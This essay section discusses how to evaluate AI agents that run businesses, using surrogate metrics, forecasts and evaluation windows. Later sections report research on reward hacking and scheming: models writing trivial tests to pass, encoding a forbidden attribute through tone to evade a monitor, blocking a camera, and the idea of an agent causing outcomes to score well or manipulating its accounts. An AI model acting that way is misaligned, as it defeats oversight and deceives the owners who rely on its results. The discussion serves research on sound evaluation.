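Suppose 100 patients all have 2 cm tumours after three months, and half of them took the drug. If both halves then live equally long, tumour size accounts for the drug's whole effect on survival, at least for tumours of that size. If the patients who took the drug die sooner because it damages the heart, part of its effect on survival doesn't come through tumour size, and the condition fails.

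When the condition holds, researchers can test for an effect on the surrogate instead of on the late outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, describes this as Prentice's aim. But checking the condition requires data on the treatment, the surrogate and the late outcome for the same patients, so researchers have to wait for the late outcome anyway. That may be why *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guide to planning medical trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

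### The surrogate index

One early measurement rarely captures the whole effect on a late outcome. A school programme might raise later wages by improving maths, language and social skills, and a maths test would miss the last two. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome.

Their method uses two sets of data. One is an experiment whose late outcomes haven't arrived yet. The other is a set of older records that contain both early measurements and late outcomes, but needn't show who received the treatment. The evaluator follows three steps:

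1. Use the older records to predict the late outcome from the early measurements and from characteristics that were fixed beforehand, such as a shop's size.
2. Apply this prediction, the surrogate index, to every case in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average index of the cases without the treatment from the average index of those with it.

If *s* stands for the early measurements and *x* for the fixed characteristics, then in a randomised experiment

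index(*s*, *x*) = average late outcome in the older records, given *s* and *x*

estimated effect = average index with the treatment − average index without it

In the simplest version, each early measurement has a fixed weight. The estimated effect on the late outcome is the weighted sum of the treatment's effects on the early measurements.

Take the shop that cut its customer support, which was ahead for over a year but had lost $30,000 by month 24. Suppose a chain makes the same cuts in randomly chosen branches. After three months, those branches earn $4,000 a month more than the others, but the share of customers who reorder is 10 percentage points lower. In invented records from older shops, each extra $1,000 of monthly profit goes with $10,000 more profit over two years, and each point off the reorder rate goes with $7,000 less. In thousands of dollars, the index gives

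estimated effect = (10 × 4) − (7 × 10) = −30

The evaluator would learn after three months that the cuts were a mistake, while the accounts still showed a gain.

Athey and colleagues show that the estimate is right on average under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: nothing else explains the early difference between the two groups. Choosing the branches at random ensures this.
- Surrogacy: this is Prentice's condition, applied to all the early measurements together. It fails if angry customers also warn their friends, because the friends' absence won't show in the reorder rate.
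- Comparability: the same early measurements lead to the same average outcome in the experiment as in the older records. It can fail if online rivals have made customers quicker to leave since then.

### A test against nine years of results

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme for welfare recipients in California. A randomised trial in Riverside had assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group, and researchers had followed both groups for 36 quarters. Over those nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

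The researchers hid Riverside's later results and tried to predict them from the results of the first few quarters. They built the index from data on 13,725 people in three other places, without using information about who had received training there.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Effect predicted by the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
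| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. An evaluator who stopped after six quarters and assumed the effect would last would have estimated nearly twice the actual nine-year average, while the index came within 0.3 points of it. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which contributed about 2 of its 6.4 points.

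With only one quarter of data, the index was much too low. Athey and colleagues know six quarters were enough because they could compare the prediction with the nine-year result. An evaluator of a new programme couldn't make that comparison, so the researchers propose a public library that records which early measurements have worked for which kinds of programme.

The prediction also depended heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the six-quarter data were consistent with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. The researchers used the hidden results to test two of the assumptions. Surrogacy passed at six quarters, but comparability failed. People in Riverside worked about 1 point less over the nine years than the early measurements implied. The prediction was still accurate, probably because a gap that is the same for everyone in Riverside cancels out when the evaluator subtracts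 one group from the other.

### When the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse

In a well-known medical case, regulators approved a drug because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat, and patients with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart problems. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes how later trials linked the drug to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate (here, arrhythmias), and a better surrogate normally goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

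The same thing could happen in a shop. Suppose its keenest customers open eight of its emails a month and spend $400 a year, while its casual customers open two and spend $100. Each extra email opened per month goes with $50 more in yearly spending. An agent starts writing misleading subject lines, such as "Problem with your order", and every customer opens two more emails a month. A surrogate index based on opened emails predicts a yearly gain of $100 per customer. In fact, nobody likes the shop any better, and irritated customers spend $20 less a year.

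Confounding caused the false prediction of a gain. People who like the shop open more of its emails and spend more, so the two are correlated even if opening an email has no effect on spending. The actual loss came from irritation, which reduces spending directly rather than through the number of emails opened.

Adding a second measurement, such as how many people unsubscribe, would probably reveal the irritation. Athey and colleagues make a similar suggestion for clickbait advertisements, which attract clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Measuring both clicks and the time people then spend on the website should reduce the error.

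More measurements don't necessarily remove confounding, though. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that an index can overestimate the late effect even when the whole effect passes through the early measurements. For example, people with a lot of free time may use a website heavily both this week and next year. An index based on that pattern could overestimate the late effect of a change that gets busy people to use the site heavily this week, because the change doesn't give them more free time next year.

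### Two hundred tests at Netflix

Online platforms have tested surrogates most often. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as 63 days. It used 200 Netflix experiments on the algorithms that personalise what members see, with 1,098 test arms in total. Each arm was a group of members who received one new version.

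One study used an "auto-surrogate", an index built only from early values of the target metric. If the target is a member's average daily activity over 63 days, the auto-surrogate predicts it from activity on each of the first 14 days. Statistical conclusions based on it agreed with those from the 63-day results about 95% of the time.

The results for launches were weaker. Suppose Netflix launches every version with a significantly positive effect. Of the versions it would have launched based on the 14-day index, 79% also had a significantly positive effect at 63 days (the precision). Those launches would have included 65% of all the versions that passed at 63 days (the recall).

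High agreement can coexist with many missed winners because most new versions aren't winners. Suppose 100 of 1,000 versions pass at 63 days. With Netflix's precision and recall, the comparison would look like this:

| | Passes at 63 days | Doesn't pass at 63 days |
|---|---|---|
| Index says launch | 65 | 17 |
| Index says don't launch | 35 | 883 |

The two methods agree on 948 of the 1,000 versions, or about 95%. But an evaluator who never launched anything would agree with the 63-day results 90% of the time while missing every winner.

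The 63-day results are also noisy. Some of the 35 missed winners may have passed by luck, and some of the 17 extra launches may have been real improvements. No version that qualified for launch under the index was significantly harmful at 63 days.

Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix should accept missing some winners. With a recall of 65%, it would need about 53% more tests to find as many winners as before, and cutting each test from 63 days to 14 could free enough capacity for up to 300% more tests. This assumes that extra tests take few resources and that the new ideas are as good as the old ones. It also treats all winners alike. If the index mainly misses versions that pay off late, faster testing would find many winners but consistently favour those that pay off early. Even 63 days is a short window for a company that wants members to stay for years.

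### What 15 platforms reported

The strongest case for short windows comes from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026), which reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, most for a few weeks or less, though they usually care about results over a quarter or a year.

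Most of the experts weren't very worried that an effect would change sign. They thought the published literature exaggerates how often this happens, since reversals make more interesting papers. In 2012 researchers at Microsoft reported that they couldn't find one experiment in which a significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction. The experts also agreed that it's often hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early effect on the target metric. They distrusted elaborate indices, partly because nobody could explain to managers why an index had changed.

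They did describe exceptions, and in other cases the effect kept its sign but changed greatly in size.

| Platform and change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |
| Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group | After 1 month, the number of posts viewed was up about 0.4% | After 2 years, overall activity was lower |
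| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | After 3 weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After 3 months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |
| Pinterest added badges | Daily users rose 7% | The gain shrank to 2.5% |

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) had earlier collected the clickbait and YouTube results. In both cases, and in the notification experiment, the platform traded quality against immediate use. People click on a bad video today and take weeks or months to decide the site isn't worth visiting. Microsoft saw the early part of this pattern when it deliberately made Bing's search results worse. Users at first put more effort into refining their searches, which could look like greater use, and then gradually came back less often.

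The size of an effect can change greatly over time. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly divided almost 35 million Pandora music listeners into nine groups and gave each group a different amount of advertising for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to the advertisements as a one-month experiment would have suggested. The first month's results had the right sign, but a manager who relied on them would have expected only a third of the eventual loss of listening and might have sold far too many advertisements.

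The number of people who use a site each day also responds slowly. For changes to social media rankings, the experts estimate that half of the long-run effect appears within about a month. If the remaining effect keeps halving each month, a one-week test shows about 15% of the total. A large test can then show whether a change helps, but not whether it helps enough to be worth making, unless the evaluator corrects for the delay.

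The true rate of reversals is uncertain. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, so the claim that reversals are rare rests largely on the experts' experience. Teams also tend to stop ordinary experiments that show very large effects in either direction, and if a team abandons a change after a bad first week, it can't observe whether the results would have recovered. Facebook found the later gain from fewer notifications only because it kept the experiment going for a year after time spent had fallen.

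### From platforms to AI agents

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot developers may face a problem similar to the platforms', for instance when they adjust a model or its standing instructions. For each change, a company with millions of users could randomly give half of them the new version, measure how often users in each group return in the first weeks, and check a few of these experiments again after six months. Most of what the platforms have learned should apply to such experiments.

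Early measurements are much harder to use for an agent that decides whether a company should enter a new market. The experts found that surrogates work well only for the kind of experiment they were learned from, and that even a surrogate learned from notification experiments can mislead when applied to changes in ranking. They also listed new products and radical changes as cases where the early value of the target metric performs badly. To learn a surrogate index purely from experiments, a platform needs at least as many long experiments as the index has early measurements. Few companies have entered enough markets to learn an index of five measurements this way, since it would take at least five entries with known results, and in practice many more because each result is noisy.

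The evaluator could instead use records of companies run by people. This is reasonable if the link between the surrogate and the outcome depends on the customers rather than on who runs the company. For example, a customer who reorders three times in three months may be equally likely to stay whether a person or an agent set the price. But the records must include decisions like the agent's. If no manager ever changed prices every hour, the evaluator can't learn from the records how customers behave after three months of hourly changes.

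Such records are also confounded. Goli and colleagues' experiment gave a reliable answer for Pandora, which researchers could compare with estimates from ordinary records. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a range of standard methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. The experts therefore preferred to learn surrogates from experiments where possible. They added that a biased index can still lead to good decisions, and two organisations had found that theirs usually did.

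If an agent keeps running the business, a surrogate measured in month three can reflect the effect of a decision the agent made in month one, but not of one it will make in month ten. Sigerson and colleagues raise the same problem for permanent changes to a website, which keep affecting people after the early measurements and so violate Prentice's condition. Surrogates are therefore better suited to judging one decision than to judging the agent that made it.

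If some late results have arrived but are too noisy to settle the matter, the evaluator can combine them with the surrogate. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, derives how to do this at Netflix:

combined score = *a* × effect on the surrogate + (1 − *a*) × effect on the target

The best value of *a*, between 0 and 1, is higher when past experiments show that the surrogate follows the target closely. It falls towards zero as the experiment grows, since a large enough experiment can measure the target directly. An evaluator with only five agent-run shops would have to rely mostly on the surrogate, but probably has few past experiments to show how closely it follows the target.

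### Optimising against a surrogate

An agent scored on a surrogate may learn to raise it without improving the outcome, as the shopping advisers did with their satisfaction ratings.

An expert at the workshop described the same problem on platforms. Suppose people who use an app on day 7 are more likely to be using it on day 60. A team that wants to improve the day-60 figure might send everyone a notification every seven days. Use on day 7 rises because of the notification, which had no part in the old correlation, so the prediction for day 60 is no longer valid. An agent scored on the reorder rate at three months could likewise raise that rate by sending large discount codes in week 11.

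The evaluator may not notice, because the index counts a reorder won with an incentive the same as one that reflects loyalty. The estimate will also look precise. Sigerson and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals around a surrogate index are often narrow because they account only for statistical noise, not for the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

Optimising against a surrogate index can still work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a company that used an index to choose which customers to target. After the first month, the effects estimated from the index were indistinguishable from those measured on 18 months of revenue. Choosing customers by their revenue in the first one to six months, without the index, didn't detectably beat the company's existing approach. Sigerson and colleagues add that the comparison between the index and the long-term results had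 little statistical power, so it could have missed a real difference.

Choosing which customers to target leaves little room to exploit an index, because the choice doesn't change what a reorder indicates about the late outcome. An agent that writes the emails, sets the discounts and redesigns the website has many more ways to raise the early numbers. Reversals like the platforms' exceptions may be rare among changes that engineers propose for ordinary reasons, but an agent that searches for whatever raises early use could find clickbait far more often.

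### How fast do forecasts lose accuracy?

Even a surrogate that nobody exploits should become less reliable as the outcome gets further away. The research organisation Rethink Priorities measured how quickly this happens in eight randomised trials in developing countries. The trials tested help such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and had results from 5 to 20 years after treatment. For each trial, researchers used the surrogate index to forecast the long-run effects from earlier surveys, then compared the forecasts with the actual effects.

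Deworming's effect on income may be harder to forecast than its effect on height, so the analysis compared forecasts made at different times for the same outcome. For example, it measured how much worse predictions of a ten-year result were with two years of data than with six.

The forecasts' squared error grew by only 0.0009 for each additional year ahead, with effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome. Over 20 years that adds 0.018, about a third of the variance in the true effects (0.054). But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0013, which would mean that more distant forecasts are slightly more accurate, to 0.0031. At the upper end, 20 years would add 0.062, and a forecaster would do better to ignore the early data and predict the average effect every time.

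The forecasts were also too low by an average of 0.047 standard deviations, and the analysis corrected for this before measuring how the error grew. A forecaster who doesn't yet know the long-run results can't make that correction. If forecasts for agents' decisions had the same bias, an evaluator would tend to undervalue decisions with lasting benefits.

Rethink Priorities cautions that researchers may be more likely to follow up trials with large early effects, which could make the long run look easier to predict than it is. Forecasts for businesses may also lose accuracy faster than forecasts for health treatments such as deworming, because rivals respond to business decisions such as a shop's price cuts. A measurement taken before rivals respond can't include the effect of their response.

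## Should a decision be scored before its outcome is known?

An evaluator who uses a surrogate still has to wait for the first results. One who can't wait that long can judge a decision by what the agent knew at the time. Many decision theorists would prefer this anyway, because a good decision made under uncertainty can turn out badly. If an agent opens a warehouse after careful research and a freak flood destroys it in month 7, the decision was still a good one.

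### A good bet that lost

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a man who could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. The gamble is worth $240 on average, so taking it is reasonable. Forty students rated the man's thinking on a scale from −30 to 30, knowing that a fair roulette wheel would decide the result and that he had no more information than they did. The average rating was 7.5 when he gambled and won and −6.5 when he gambled and lost, even though his reasoning was the same.

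The man's rating depended even on the result of a gamble he turned down. When he took the $200, his rating was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

People tend to rate the same decision higher when it turns out well. Baron and Hershey called this outcome bias and found it in all five of their experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 to 3. One was a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years to life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 if the patient recovered and −0.05 if he died. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said outcomes shouldn't affect the ratings, but outcomes had affected theirs. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this experiment with 692 people and found the bias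 again.

Outcome bias can also lead people to trust the worse decision-maker. In the fifth experiment, another student drew cards on a participant's behalf, and each red card won both of them $20. The student drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck that was half red. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but it's a mistake after a red card. When the student won both times, and so had switched by mistake, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. When the student lost both times, and so had been right to switch, three became more willing and 12 less.

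Baron and Hershey accept outcomes as evidence of a decision's quality when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to hide it. Outcomes also help people learn the odds when similar decisions recur. Both conditions often apply to AI agents, since the odds in a real business aren't known. An evaluator should therefore consider results without giving any one of them too much weight.

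### Reviewing the reasoning

One way to judge a decision early is to give an expert only the agent's log up to the moment of the decision. The expert can check whether the agent had its facts right, considered the alternatives and risked no more than the owner could afford to lose. An expert who has run shops, for example, might notice that a plan to cut customer support doesn't estimate how many customers will leave.

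There seems to be little direct evidence on how well such reviews predict results. Investors who react to an acquisition are in effect reviewing it with money at stake, and their reaction over three days had almost no relation to how the deals turned out.

Developers often use a language model to judge decisions because it is cheap. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) compared systems that make a series of decisions about when to intervene. The AI judge gave its highest rank to the system with the worst outcome score. That system recommended too many interventions, in the long, confident prose that AI judges tend to favour. The outcome scores came from an artificial reference instead of real results, so this is only a warning that an AI judge's rankings and outcomes can diverge.

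AI judges may also overlook reasoning errors when the final answer is correct, a known bias listed in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased* (2026). This resembles outcome bias, and hiding the result from the judge should help. Stronger models make better judges, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that one of the stronger judges still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places. A majority vote among several judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes.

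### Forecasts for dated checkpoints

An evaluator can also require the agent to state, when it makes a decision, how likely certain results are by certain dates. For the warehouse that costs 30 a month for six months and then earns 20 a month, the agent might forecast:

- a 90% chance that the builders finish by month 6
- a 70% chance that the warehouse brings in at least 15 in month 8
- a 75% chance that the project has broken even by month 18

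At the end of month 8, the accounts still show a loss of 140 if everything has gone to plan. But the evaluator can already check two of the forecasts.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is a common way to grade such forecasts:

Brier score = (probability − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose the agent believes the second forecast has a 70% chance of coming true. The table shows the score it can expect from reporting different probabilities.

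| Probability reported | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The agent does best by reporting what it believes. This holds for any belief, because if *q* is the true chance and *p* the reported one,

average score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The second term is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The gap between the forecast and the result has to be squared because otherwise an honest 70% would average 0.42 and a false claim of certainty 0.30, so the agent would score better by exaggerating.

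An evaluator can learn little from a single forecast, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time, but can learn a lot from a few dozen. If an agent gives 20 independent events a 90% chance each and only 14 happen, the evaluator can be fairly sure that the agent is overconfident, because if its forecasts were accurate, 14 or fewer would happen only about 1% of the time. The evaluator should choose the checkpoints, because otherwise the agent could fill its record with near-certain predictions, such as that the shop will still be open next week.

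Good forecasts don't guarantee good decisions. An agent might correctly predict that cutting support will drive customers away and then cut it anyway. The forecasts help show whether the agent understood the consequences, but someone still has to judge whether the decision made sense given those consequences.

The rule also rewards honesty only if the agent can't affect the outcome. The term *q*(1 − *q*) is zero for events that are certain, so an agent can improve its score by making outcomes more predictable. If it forecast that the warehouse would fail and then secretly caused the failure, it would get a perfect score of 0 instead of 0.21. That makes the Brier score risky as the main reward for training an agent that also runs the business.

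### Longer rewards, more ways to cheat

A longer window may make an agent trained on its scores less short-sighted, but *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes a danger in lengthening it. In reinforcement learning, an episode is the period whose results count towards the reward for an action. A model that cares only about reward within the episode may still deceive its developers to get it, especially if the episode is long.

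A longer episode gives the agent more reason to interfere with the measurement, because more schemes can raise its reward before the episode ends. In Carlsmith's example of a month-long episode, the model has an incentive to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would raise its reward within the month. A longer episode also gives the agent more time to carry out such an attempt. An agent rewarded five minutes after each decision can do little more than describe the decision misleadingly, while one rewarded on six months of accounts could reclassify costs or persuade the owner to adopt a more flattering measure of profit.

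Carlsmith suspects that training on long episodes makes longer-term goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets more practice at thinking about distant consequences, but admits that part of this intuition is hazy. Carlsmith doesn't claim that month-long training, for example, directly teaches a model to care about what happens after the month, since training would generally penalise a model that gave up reward within the month for something later.

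There also isn't enough time to train an agent on many year-long episodes one after another. A developer could instead reward short-term behaviour that seems likely to produce profit a year later. Carlsmith thinks this could work if the supervisor judges well and is hard to manipulate. But such judgements are noisier than results. A supervisor might be able to tell that a company is on course to succeed in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm.

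Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer wouldn't want. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, recent models often reason about how their developers evaluate them and then cheat in several steps, even in products the public uses.

### Rewarding approval instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method meant to prevent cheating that takes several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The difference from ordinary reinforcement learning is in how an action earns credit:

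ordinary credit = immediate reward + later rewards

MONA credit = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be, made without seeing its results. An agent could still learn to rebuild a website at a cost of 6 a month, because an overseer who expects the gains would approve. But if the agent uses its first step to set up a trick that pays off in its second, training doesn't credit the first step with that payoff. The agent therefore has no reason to learn to set up the trick unless the first step looks good to the overseer.

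The researchers tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash in two tasks with two steps each. Agents trained with MONA received the same feedback as agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded if the code passed those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward during training but did better on tests the researchers had withheld.

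In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is the most an agent could score without using nationality.

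A third experiment varied the window directly. On a small grid, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. The further ahead rewards were counted in training, the more often the agent blocked the camera, which supports Carlsmith's argument in a very simple setting. But when the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer window to do the task well.

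Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise in which the developer counts real rewards for a limited number of steps and uses the overseer's approval for everything after that. For a shop, this might mean three months of actual profit plus an overseer's estimate of the shop's value at that point. They warn that the effects of such a mixture are hard to predict.

MONA reduces performance because agents don't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would rarely, if ever, produce such a move. They proved that MONA would find the best strategy if the overseer judged the future value of every action perfectly, but no overseer of a real business can do that. In January 2025 they advised developers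 not to use MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak to justify the loss in performance.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the grid experiment with one that had learned from examples. In the original results, agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases, while agents trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath's best agent with a learned overseer also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with a million for the original agents, and most of Heath's settings had only one run. An agent that can barely do the task may also be unable to cheat at it, so the result doesn't show that imperfect approval is safe.

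### Approval or outcomes?

MONA conflicts with the hindsight simulation of Liang and colleagues, because their evaluator sees a simulated outcome and MONA's overseer must not see one. Each side has evidence of how the other's method can fail.

Scoring a decision by a reviewer's approval fails when the agent can shape what the reviewer expects. The shopping advisers trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked, and MONA wouldn't have stopped them, because the lie takes only one step. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to make its plan look as good as possible.

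Outcome rewards fail when the agent can shape the outcome measure. In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the outcome when a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy, so nationality affected the loans again. The researchers expect the same problem if an overseer relies on a prediction market, where traders bet on results. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing the reason for their prediction.

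Farquhar and colleagues prefer approval for very capable future systems because, they argue, cheating in a single step is usually easier to detect and less damaging than cheating across several steps. This depends on how much a single step decides. A misleading line in a weekly report may be easy to catch, but if one step is a recommendation to sell the company, a single lie can do serious damage.

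A reviewer's approval is a better basis for scoring when outcomes take too long to arrive, or when the agent has many ways to influence them, for example because it keeps the accounts. The reviewer must also be able to understand each step and check the agent's claims against another source. Outcomes are better when they arrive soon and someone other than the agent measures them. A portfolio agent whose trades are too small to move prices can't change the value of its holdings, so its owner has little reason to rely on a reviewer's opinion, though it may take years to tell skill from luck. Outcomes are also better when the agent understands the problem better than any available reviewer, because the reviewer would reject some of its best ideas.

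An agent that runs a business may write the reports that the reviewer reads and also keep the accounts that determine its reward. Changing the length of the evaluation window won't fix that. The owner first has to make one of these independent of the agent, for instance by getting the cash balance directly from the bank or by having the reviewer phone a few customers.

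## How should an evaluator set the window?

Even when the results come from a source the agent can't alter, the evaluator has to decide when to stop counting them. Health economists have an official rule for a similar choice. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost. In its appraisal manual, NICE (2022) asks for a time horizon long enough to include every important difference in costs or outcomes between the treatments. If one treatment helps patients live longer, the horizon is usually the rest of their lives. A shorter one can be justified if the treatments don't affect survival differently and their other differences end fairly soon.

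This rule would correctly reject a six-month test of a website that pays off in its second year. But it only sets how far ahead to count results, not how long to watch. Few medical trials follow every patient until death, so analysts extrapolate from the trial's results. NICE asks them to compare several assumptions about the later years, including that the benefit ends when the treatment does.

In a randomised trial, the comparison group is about as good a benchmark in the third year as in the first. Evaluators of AI agents often have no such group, and the errors in their benchmarks add up each month. Extending the window until every effect of an agent's decisions has appeared could therefore make the measurement less accurate.

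### Balancing the three errors

Suppose an agent makes the same kind of decision in *N* shops, and the evaluator counts the results for *H* months. In thousands of dollars, each decision eventually adds 20 to a shop's profit. The expected squared error of the average measured effect is

squared error = 400e^(−*H*/6) + (*dH*)² + 100*H*/*N*

- The first term is truncation. After *H* months, 20e^(−*H*/12) of the gain is still to come, which is 7.4 after one year and 2.7 after two. Squaring it gives 400e^(−*H*/6).
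- The second term is benchmark error. The benchmark is wrong by *d* each month, so it is wrong by *dH* in total.
- The last term is noise. Chance events give each shop's monthly profit a standard deviation of 10, or a variance of 100. The variance grows with the number of months, and averaging over *N* independent shops divides it by *N*.

The formula squares truncation error and benchmark error separately because the evaluator doesn't know whether the benchmark is too high or too low. In a particular case, the two errors might partly cancel.

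The best window is the value of *H* that minimizes the total. The table also gives the typical error at that window, which is the square root of the total.

| Shops | Monthly benchmark error | Best window | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 19.5 months | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 21.6 months | 5.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 25.2 months | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 39.0 months | 2.1 |

These numbers are illustrative, and a real evaluator would have to estimate each of them. With the flawed benchmark, using ten times as many shops lengthens the best window by only two months. Even an unlimited number of shops would not lengthen it past 22 months, because the benchmark's error would still grow. Randomly chosen comparison shops remove that error, and with 1,000 shops the best window is 39 months. A better comparison group therefore lengthens the useful window more than extra data does. Goldsmith-Pinkham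 and Lyu similarly preferred losing bidders as a comparison group to any model of long-run share returns.

The rows without benchmark error apply only if the comparison group is so large that it adds almost no noise. If the comparison group is only as large as the agent's group, and just as noisy, the last term doubles. The best window for 1,000 shops is then about 35 months, still far longer than with the flawed benchmark. For 100 shops, the best window is 21 months and the typical error is 7.4, slightly larger than with the flawed benchmark. An evaluator with few shops may therefore do better by accepting a small benchmark error.

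The evaluator doesn't have to find the best window exactly. In the first row, every window from 14 to 27 months has a typical error within about 10% of the minimum. A three-month or five-year window more than doubles the error. The payoff delay matters more than small changes in the other numbers. If the gains took twice as long to arrive, the best window in the first row would be 28 months instead of 19.5.

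### A procedure for choosing

An evaluator can turn this into five steps:

1. Draw the payoff path that each important kind of decision should follow.
2. Before the agent starts, write down the main window, the benchmark and the rule for valuing unfinished projects.
3. Publish the results at every window, and mark the main one.
4. Estimate the value of what remains at the close, and give the score with and without it.
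5. Keep following at least some of the decisions after the close.

The payoff path comes first because it rules out some windows. The warehouse project described earlier would show a loss over a 12-month window even if everything went to plan. The path also matters if the owner wants to limit losses. An owner who shut down any project that was 100 behind would stop every warehouse project in month 4.

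The evaluator can draw the path using records from similar businesses, surrogates that have worked before, or the agent's own dated forecasts. If the sources disagree, a longer window is somewhat safer. In the first row of the table, a window 7.5 months too long does about as much harm as one 5.5 months too short.

Writing down the window in advance stops anyone from choosing it after seeing the results. Suppose an agent with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to work, or to do harm, on any one date. If its developer checks the running total after 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, the chance of at least one misleading result is about 13%. The chance is higher still if the developer can also choose among benchmarks. If results come more slowly than expected during the test, the evaluator can reasonably add a longer window, but should still report the result for the original one.

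Publishing results for every window lets readers see whether an agent's lead was still growing when the test ended. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that ran 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. All 15 runs ended with more money than they started with, but in 13 of them the business grew more slowly between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45. That slowdown is a reason not to predict a year's profit by doubling the 180-day figure. It doesn't prove that the agents were getting worse, since the seasons and the stock had also changed.

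Follow-up after the window closes is expensive, so the evaluator might track only a random sample of decisions. The sample should include projects that the agent or the owner abandoned, because otherwise the long-run results will cover only those that looked good early. Sigerson and colleagues collected the views of platform experts, who concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. The experts thought a few such experiments were often worth the cost, since even one can reveal whether a surrogate predicts late results.

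### Valuing what remains at the close

A terminal value adds an estimate of later results to the score, which reduces truncation without a longer wait. Suppose the evaluator can correctly estimate half of the gain still to come. In the formula above, with 100 shops and the flawed benchmark, the best window then falls from 19.5 months to 12.7, and the typical error falls from 7.1 to 5.6. A rough terminal value can help as much as adding 900 shops.

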